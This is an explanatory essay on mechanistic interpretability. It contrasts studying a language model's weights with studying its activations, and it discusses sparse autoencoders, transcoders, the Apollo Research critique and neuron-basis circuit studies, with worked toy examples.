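# Weight-space and activation-space interpretability: what a model's parameters reveal that its activations do not

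## What is the difference between studying a model's weights and studying its activations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, step by step and in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. An explanation can start from the network's weights or from its activations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with the input. A language model applies the same weights to a recipe and to a page of legal text, but its activations on the two are very different.

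Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, liken a model's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled computer program. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes working from weights alone as closer to reading a program, and working from activations as closer to watching it run. The analogy is a good one, though no programmer wrote this program and its variables have no names.

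### Matrices, the residual stream and the layers

Activations come in lists, called vectors, and weights in rectangular tables, called matrices. A network's basic operation is to multiply an activation vector x by a weight matrix W, which gives another vector, y = Wx. Each row of W contains one weight for every entry of x. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products gives one entry of y, the dot product of that row and x. The dot product is positive when x points in roughly the same direction as the row, negative when it points in roughly the opposite direction, and zero when the two are at right angles (orthogonal).

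Several matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one, so networks apply a nonlinear activation function between them. The simplest common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix maps each token to a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that runs through the model at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads its input from the stream and writes its output back by adding it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the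 model uses these scores to predict the next token.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token position separately. Its input matrix multiplies the residual stream vector, the activation function acts on each entry of the result, and its output matrix maps the result back into the stream. The entries between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. For the experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer transformer at the company Goodfire. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, the usual four per dimension.

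An attention head uses four matrices to move information from one token position to another. The query matrix turns the stream at the current token into a short vector, and the key matrix does the same at each position the head can draw on. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The value matrix produces another short vector at each position. The head averages these value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern, and the output matrix maps the average back into the stream at the current token. Elhage and colleagues observe that, in the simplified transformers they study, the four matrices matter only in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices determines which positions the head draws on, and the product of the output and value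 matrices determines what it carries over from them.

(Many papers call the fractions in the attention pattern "attention weights". The name is unfortunate, because the fractions depend on the input and so are activations.)

Since all layers add to the same stream, researchers can also multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the result virtual weights. Each one is the strength of the direct connection between two units, which may be many layers apart, and can be computed without any input text.

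### Features, and the tools for finding them in activations

Studying activations one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the one-layer language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, which has one axis for each entry of the activation vector. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along one axis.

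In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this assumption as a formula in which the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They also admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and they consider three working definitions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) develops the idea that features can occupy several dimensions at once. "One feature, one direction" is therefore a working assumption, though most methods in this field rely on it.

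A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model stores more features than that by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes false signals, called interference. For example, suppose five directions are spread evenly around a flat circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the dot product with each neighbouring direction is about 0.31, even though neither neighbouring feature is present. In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, the number of features stored depended on how often they occurred. Given two dimensions and five features that were usually all present, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, because rare features seldom occur together and because a ReLU with a negative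 offset can remove small false signals. The overlaps also produce virtual weights that do nothing useful, known as interference weights.

If the directions overlap and do not line up with neurons, the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder adds up one direction for each nonzero number. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers in the list. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Each unit of such a dictionary is called a latent. Many papers also call it a feature, which blurs the difference between a property that the model represents and a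 unit that the SAE has learned.

An SAE learns to reproduce its input, while a transcoder, which has nearly the same design, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give each latent an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector, which is what the latent adds to the output. The influence of an early latent on a later one is the early latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is the same for every input. The dot product is therefore a fact about weights, but most of those weights belong to the transcoders and not to the trained model, whose own weights are called its native parameters.

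Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer transformer, using a variant in which each latent can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Its top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of a diverse set of prompts, chosen so that the original model was right but not very confident. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even when the outputs match, the replacement model may use different mechanisms to produce them. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models match when their internals are perturbed.

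The usual way to disturb a model is ablation, which means removing or shrinking a part of it to see what changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a typical way to ablate a transcoder latent. The method sets the latent's activation to zero, calculates how much the transcoder's output changes, and adds that difference to the output of the real MLP layer while the model runs. Researchers can also ablate weights by subtracting a piece of a matrix and running the model without it.

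### One direction read, one direction written

In an ordinary transformer, the individual entries of a weight matrix are poor units of analysis. The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues explains that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the numbers in those matrices without changing the model's behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does use single entries as its unit, but it studies models trained to favour a small number of non-zero weights.

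A rank-one matrix is a better candidate. It is built from a direction to read, v, and a direction to write, u, and each of its entries is the product of an entry of u and an entry of v. Given an input x, it outputs u multiplied by the dot product of v and x, so the component of x orthogonal to v has no effect on the output.

Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the classic way to find such a sum. It delivers read directions that are all at right angles to one another, write directions that are too, and a strength for each pair, called its singular value. Take the 2-by-2 matrix W with rows (3, 5) and (4, 0). Nothing about those four numbers suggests it, but W is the sum of these two pieces:

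| Piece | Reads | Writes | Rows of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 4) and (2, 2) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) and (2, −2) |

This is the SVD of W, except that the SVD conventionally scales every direction to length one and keeps the lengths separately as singular values (about 6.3 for A and 3.2 for B).

For the input x = (1, 1), the full matrix gives (3 + 5, 4 + 0) = (8, 4). Piece A reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (4, 2) = (8, 4), which is the entire output. Piece B reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing, because the input is orthogonal to its read direction. Ablating B would change nothing on this input or any other with two equal entries, but on (1, 0) it would change the output from (3, 4) to (4, 2). Inspecting W entry by entry would not reveal that B is inactive on (1, 1), since every non-zero entry of W takes part in that calculation.

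The same thing happens in real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues name two ways parameters can go unused on an input. They may read directions orthogonal to the activations, as B did, or feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero.

SVD splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, but it can't produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix with a 768-dimensional input therefore yields at most 768 pieces, even if more features than that share the space. SVD also decomposes each matrix separately, without accounting for what later layers do with the output. Newer parameter decomposition methods also produce rank-one pieces, but without either restriction.

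### What weights settle and what activations show

Suppose someone studies the matrix W through its activations, and every input in the dataset happens to have two equal entries. All the outputs are then multiples of (8, 4). A alone would produce the same outputs, and so would A plus ten times B. No analysis of these activations could therefore recover B, although it can be found in the weights.

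Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on all possible inputs, while tools such as SAEs depend on a particular dataset and can miss whatever that data leaves out. This difference in coverage is large even for small models. The transformer of Bushnaq and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and accepts 512 of them at a time, which allows more than 10^2,400 full-length inputs. Its 67 million parameters determine the output on every one of these inputs, but researchers could only ever record activations on a tiny fraction of them.

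A model's weights determine its output for any given input, but the information in them can be very hard to extract. Atkinson retrained part of a small image classifier 60,000 times, each time to pick out one of 1,000 classes, and then trained a transformer to name the class from the retrained weights alone. The transformer was right 71.3% of the time, far above chance, but only after he added copies of the classifiers with their neurons in shuffled order. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the behaviour, so the transformer had to learn to ignore such differences.

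Weights also don't show which inputs occur or what those inputs mean. Someone who had only W could study piece B at length without learning that no input ever reaches it. A commenter on the Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects that even someone who fully knows a classifier's weights can't judge its safety without knowing what the two classes are, since identical weights could be safe on one problem and unsafe on another. That seems right for an abstract classifier. The objection is weaker for a language model, because the embedding and unembedding matrices connect the model's inputs and outputs to a vocabulary that people can read. Multiplying those two matrices is enough to show that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". But we can't learn from the vocabulary what people will type, and the parts of the model between the two matrices have no ready-made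 labels.

Activations have the opposite problem of carrying too much information about the data. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a model whose two input variables always lie on a complicated curve in the data, although the model treats them as unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations, and an analyst may well mistake it for something the model has learned.

Most interpretability work has nevertheless studied activations. The essay attributes this to activations having fewer dimensions than weights. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, an MLP layer has 3,072 neuron activations per token and about 4.7 million weights in its two matrices. Activations also provide more data. A model has only one set of weights, but it produces new activations with every token it processes, so methods like the SAE can train on billions of samples.

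The other attraction of studying activations is that they come with examples. To find out what a latent stands for, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and looks at the passages where the latent is most active. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents in shuffled order, without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that SAEs and transcoders mainly characterise what information is represented, not how the weights process it. But a weight has no example passages of its own. It connects two units, and a researcher can't interpret it until both are labelled. To study weights, Voss and colleagues first had to label the neurons at either end, using synthetic images that show what each neuron responds to.

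## Why analyse the model's own parameters instead of a learned approximation?

Unlike a raw weight matrix, SAEs and transcoders provide parts that people can label. Anyone who argues for going back to the native parameters therefore has to show that the learned parts are wrong, at least for some purposes. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this in January 2025, in the essay that contains the earlier example of the curve. They claim that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

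Features of the activations are the parts that give the shortest description, in bits, of the vectors at a layer. Features of the model are the parts that give the simplest graph of the whole computation. Each feature is a node in that graph, with an edge to every later feature it helps compute. With a good choice of features, the graph has few edges, and its nodes fall into groups that do separate jobs.

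The two sets of features could be the same, but SAE training does not ensure it. An SAE trains on the vectors at one layer, and what later layers do with those vectors does not affect the result. The same is true of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The Apollo researchers illustrate the problem with four invented examples, and other groups have run experiments relevant to some of them.

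### Structure in the data that the model ignores

The example of the curve that the model ignores matters because a large body of text contains far more statistical relationships than a finite model can learn to use. The unused relationships still shape the activations, because activations are transformed inputs. Understanding a model's activations completely could therefore be harder than understanding the model.

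One way to test this is to use a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For one kind of copy, they drew each weight matrix from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the corresponding trained matrix. They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE, based on text that activated each one. To score each explanation, they marked tokens in new passages and asked a language model to use the explanation to identify the passages with the right tokens marked.

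In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding of every token occurrence with a fresh random vector as a control, the scores fell to near chance. So the SAEs were picking up regularities in the text. Even in a random network, a given token always enters as the same vector, and most tokens are rare, which gives the input the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even amplify this structure, but they don't determine which.

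The scores did not capture some differences between the trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider spread of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract than a word. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, however deep the layer. The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear separation in a one-layer model. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs. An SAE on a trained model may well contain learned features, but a good explanation of a latent is weak evidence that the latent is one of them.

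Several people who replied to the essay proposed a more direct check. If a latent stands for something the model uses, pushing the activations along the latent's direction should change the output in the way its label predicts. This intervention, called steering, can expose a latent that affects nothing, but a latent can pass the test even when its direction is inaccurate. Suppose the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that later layers read. Pushing the activations one unit along the latent's direction changes what those layers read by 0.8, so the output will change much as predicted, even though the latent's direction is about 37 degrees off. The Apollo researchers made this objection in general terms, and added that nobody knows exactly what the output should look like after a push.

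One commenter who favoured such tests granted that they are less useful than a method that finds only features of the model in the first place, but argued that a reliable test would let researchers try many methods and keep the good ones. That seems right, and most fields make progress this way, but it leaves open where better methods will come from.

Looking at a layer's input and output together doesn't help much in this example either. If an MLP layer only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder will still learn a latent for each stretch of the curve and map it to the rotated stretch. The Apollo researchers agree that ordinary transcoders have this problem, although they think transcoders are a step in the right direction.

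### Dictionaries that do not match the model's

Suppose that the activations lie along a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents can cover it in 500 short segments, each with its own latent. The model might handle the same curve with 100 directions, spaced widely along most of its length and closely in the few places where small differences matter to later layers. Both dictionaries describe the curve well, but few of their entries will match. According to the Apollo researchers, SAEs trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small split the curve that encodes each token's position into such segments.

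If many dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, two SAEs trained on those activations can learn different features, and they often do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement across several layers, three language models and two datasets. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but doesn't provide a complete list of the features the model uses. The Apollo researchers also report, though without figures, that SAEs trained on different datasets find very different features.

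A later study makes the disagreement between seeds look less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface features of the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model in which SAEs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them up differently.

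For example, one SAE might describe a plane by two directions at right angles, and another by the same two directions rotated 45 degrees within the plane. Each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its closest counterpart, so a comparison of latents would count them as different, even though both pairs describe the same plane. The vectors in the plane may give no reason to prefer either pair. Later layers could provide a reason if they read one of these directions and not the others.

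Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the latents are correct, because all the SAEs could make the same mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations from known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each activation vector the sum of about 20 of them, and trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents each. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common. The other three types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200 directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 counting as a match.

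In real text, some features are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues built this imbalance into their artificial data, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them from the most frequent features. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from a dictionary that is mostly wrong. TopK's success seems slightly at odds with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did. Perhaps real activations are not much like sums of independent random directions, in which case success on the artificial data is weak evidence of success on real activations.

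Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. Some of these had decoder directions frozen at random values, some had frozen encoders, and some had decoder directions that could move only if they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. The handicapped SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones:

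| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact through the latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The limit of 0.8 still allows a direction to change substantially during training. A direction of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, which training can set freely. The results therefore don't show that random dictionaries work as well as learned ones. The last row still weakens the reply about interventions, because the editing test is an intervention and the restricted SAEs did as well on it as the ordinary ones.

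An SAE can also learn combinations of features instead of the separate features the model uses. In the third Apollo example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two latents active on every input, or it could learn the four combinations, with only one active. Because training rewards sparsity, the SAE learns the combinations and has no latent for "red".

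This doesn't always happen. If inputs typically contained three colours and three shapes at once, the combinations would need nine active latents and the separate properties only six, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate properties. But the sparser dictionary isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Later layers might use the combinations even when the separate properties need fewer active latents.

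One commenter thought that the distinction hardly mattered, because the effect of "red" on later layers can be recovered from the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and people most want to know whether the model represents colour and shape at all. The commenter also argued that the model doesn't compute in human concepts anyway, so every interpretation is a translation, and a readable one is useful even if the model groups things differently. An Apollo researcher answered that this defence applies equally to plain neurons. Every feature is a combination of neuron activations, and the neurons reproduce the activations without error, yet people turned to SAEs because neurons were so hard to understand.

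A dictionary that merges colour and shape is much easier to read than a list of neurons, but the number of latents grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes, merging turns 20 latents into 100. A later unit that responds to red then has ten incoming connections instead of one, and an analyst has to notice that the ten belong together.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes two problems with approximations. An approximation has a simplicity problem if it captures the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by covering a curve with many separate latents, and a mechanistic faithfulness problem if it captures the wrong mechanism. Olah considers both serious but worries more about faithfulness. He is fairly relaxed about SAEs as long as people use them only to describe what the activations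 contain. He thinks the resulting features won't mislead anyone about the contents, though they may be a poor basis for understanding the computation.

### Squaring a number with three neurons

The fourth Apollo example is harder to attribute to a clumsy choice of units. In it, an MLP layer approximates x² with ten hidden neurons, but three are enough to show the problem. A three-neuron version computes ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and outputs their sum with weights 1, 2 and 2. The output equals x² exactly at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 3, for example, the hidden vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

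Someone who studies only the hidden vectors might start with PCA. For these four inputs the first principal component is proportional to about (1, 0.74, 0.33), and it accounts for 95% of the variance, so the analysis looks like a success. But the next layer reads the direction (1, 2, 2). The cosine between the two is only 0.81, and reading along the principal component gives the wrong function:

| x | Hidden vector | Reading along (1, 0.74, 0.33) | Output with weights (1, 2, 2) | Output with weights (1, 0, 0) |
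|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 4.8 | 9 | 3 |

A more sophisticated method than PCA wouldn't help. The last column shows the output of a second network, which has the same three neurons but different output weights and returns x itself. Its hidden vectors are identical to the first network's on every input, so no analysis of the hidden vectors alone can show which network computes a square. The direction that matters appears only in the next weight matrix, where it can be read directly.

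This is hardly a discovery in such a small network, since the output matrix has only one row, so the Apollo researchers describe a larger case. An MLP layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each with the help of ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function takes up a ten-dimensional subspace of the neuron activations, and perhaps only one direction in it matters. The subspaces would need 800,000 dimensions to avoid overlapping, but the layer has only 40,000, so they overlap heavily. An SAE would find many directions that lie in these subspaces but aren't the ones the model uses. These directions might look meaningful, because each would tend to be active when its function is in use. The problem would show up only when someone tried to work out how they affect the next layer, because their effects would be hard to disentangle.

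One commenter doubted that this happens much in practice. They argued that even if five or ten latents together represent x², those latents are active on the inputs where the model needs x², and x² itself should be visible further downstream, for example with a transcoder. An Apollo researcher replied that a transcoder would probably find it, though an ordinary one might struggle because it would have to combine many latents to build a square. The argument depends a good deal on how common such by-products are in a real language model, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

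Another commenter pointed out that gradients, like activations, are an alternative to reading weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden vector measures how much the output changes when each hidden neuron changes. In the small network above, it is (1, 2, 2) on every input, which is the direction we were looking for. The Apollo researchers agreed that gradients contain information that activations lack. In a project on weights, one of them had tried to train a decomposition with a sparsity penalty on gradient-based estimates of importance. He had found it brittle and painful to train, but he warned against assuming that SAEs would behave the same way.

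End-to-end SAEs, the subject of *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), use downstream information in another way. During training, researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and penalise any change in the model's predictions. In the small network, a reconstruction error in the direction (2, −1, 0) would not be penalised, because it leaves the output unchanged (2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0). Ordinary SAE training would needlessly reduce that error. End-to-end SAEs trained with two different seeds also gave similar results, though that is a weaker property than finding the same latents twice.

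The Apollo researchers see this reply as a concession. They had claimed only that decomposing activations in isolation doesn't work, which follows if finding the model's features requires information about its computation. They accept that their examples aren't conclusive, and one of them pointed out that the essay's title includes "may be doomed" for that reason. Several readers still considered the activations of a single layer a good place to start.

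The examples strongly support using downstream information, but their support for decomposing weights is weaker. Gradients, later activations and the model's predictions can all supply some of the missing information. The essay lists activations and gradients from more layers as one remedy and weights as another. It presents weights as attractive because one might split them into circuits without decomposing activations first.

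### A transcoder is a different kind of function

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder's account of an MLP layer is hard to relate to the parameters and nonlinearities that do the computing, because the transcoder is a different function that gives similar outputs. It usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, and its encoder and decoder vectors appear nowhere in the model. This argument applies even to approximations that take downstream effects into account.

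They name two practical consequences. First, if a transcoder latent seems to be responsible for a behaviour that a developer wants to remove, the developer can subtract the latent's contribution every time the model runs, but removing the behaviour from the model itself requires knowing which weights produce it, and the transcoder doesn't provide that. Second, a transcoder learns to match a layer on its training inputs, and the match may not hold on inputs of a different kind.

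Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a different computation from the layer it approximates. The layer computes the absolute value of each entry in a vector, which takes two neurons per entry, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse vectors found this solution. Olah then made one vector, with ones in its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that was active on the repeated vector and returned the whole vector at once, even though the layer does not treat that vector differently from any other.

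The cause is again the reward for sparsity. Handling the repeated vector entry by entry takes three active latents, while memorising it takes one. The two methods give the same output on the repeated vector but different outputs on nearby vectors. For example, a memorising latent could add up the first three entries, subtract 2 and write the result to all three outputs. It would correctly return (1, 1, 1) for (1, 1, 1), but for (0.9, 1, 1) it would return (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 1, 1). Each of the three outputs would depend on all three inputs, while in the real layer each output depends on one.

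As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to also match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent almost completely. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian on a given input is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active neuron, each built from that neuron's input and output weights, so matching it gives the transcoder information about the native weights. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, nine small components of the Jacobian will be by-products that a good explanation should leave out.

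Working one layer at a time at least limits how far a transcoder can stray from the model's computation, because it has to match the model's output at every layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step. Cross-layer transcoders, the variant that Ameisen and colleagues used, have more freedom, because a latent can read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model built from Boolean logic, where the true circuit is known, to show that such transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, which gives the right outputs but leaves out the intermediate steps.

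Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which activated a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. Cross-layer transcoders merged the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but if the model does pass information back and forth between the two kinds of latents, the graph hides it.

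The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the best transcoder had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. These errors add up from layer to layer, which helps explain why the 18-layer replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's only half the time.

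To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adding the missing part back at every layer and holding the attention patterns fixed, so that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. They then changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the gap grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, but on this test they matched the original model's mechanisms no better and, if anything, slightly worse.

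The added corrections are themselves unexplained, and on unusual inputs they can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. For the scrambled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. A safety researcher would particularly want an explanation in such a case.

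The graphs can still be useful. Across pairs of latents, the influence that the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, and a rough guide may be good enough for that. Editing weights or predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs requires a more accurate guide.

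Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* argues that all methods that learn a dictionary from activations treat a layer's weights as a black box, and that larger SAEs produce ever finer features without converging on one account of how the model works. One of the company's researchers describes the outcome as "a lot about the structure of the dataset, and not so much the computations". Goodfire instead splits the weights themselves into parts.

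Learning about the dataset can be useful, though. The commenter who objected that a classifier's weights can't show whether it is safe gave another reason to keep studying activations. He argued that the weights of a model that works well contain traces of its training data, but only of what helped with its task, so other things a person would need to know about the inputs may be missing entirely. He added that studying either weights or activations is unlikely to reveal a concept that the model should have but lacks.

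That is a good argument against working with weights alone, but it gives little reason to trust a transcoder's account of the computation. A researcher can use data to learn what the inputs mean and still read the computation from the weights.

### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Both arguments assume a choice between a learned dictionary and a decomposition of the weights, but an older option is to use the neurons as they are. A neuron reads a direction given by one row of the MLP's input matrix and writes a direction given by one column of its output matrix, so an explanation in terms of neurons already uses the model's own parameters. Researchers mostly gave up on this approach because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

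Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. The team looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject–verb agreement. For instance, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

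To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. To measure completeness, they set the circuit itself to its average activations and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, roughly as good as circuits made of SAE latents. This notion of faithfulness differs from Olah's because it concerns only the output.

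Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier disappointing results with neurons to two choices of method. First, previous comparisons treated the entries of the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, as neurons. These entries have no special status, like the axes of the residual stream, because the activation function doesn't act on each of them separately. It does act separately on each activation between the two matrices, and using those activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was the usual method of estimating each neuron's importance. The remaining gap to SAEs closed when they replaced it with one that computes gradients through a linearised copy of the model.

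Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known case study by Anthropic researchers, who had used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the repeat, 257 neurons had a large influence on the answer. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those from the transcoder study, even though the two studies used different models. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling a group up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

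Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about state capitals. A developer could make a similar change permanent by rescaling the neuron's output weights, which isn't possible with a transcoder latent because it isn't part of the model.

In an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on every measure. But they selected neurons by zeroing all activations below a threshold, and a neuron can be very active without mattering to the output. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had tried the obvious comparison of neurons with transcoder latents under the same tracing method. The two results don't contradict each other, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that neurons can give useful insights.

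Small circuits on narrow tasks show that a learned dictionary isn't necessary for finding a small set of parts that controls a behaviour, so anyone who proposes a new dictionary should first compare it with neurons. They don't show that the neurons in them are easy to understand. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things can still be essential for subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons and excluded 12 others from their circuits by hand, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

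Attention is the larger gap, because both groups' tracing methods hold the attention patterns fixed. They show what a head carried over from an earlier token but not why it attended to that token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out that a head attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". That part of the computation depends on the query and key matrices.

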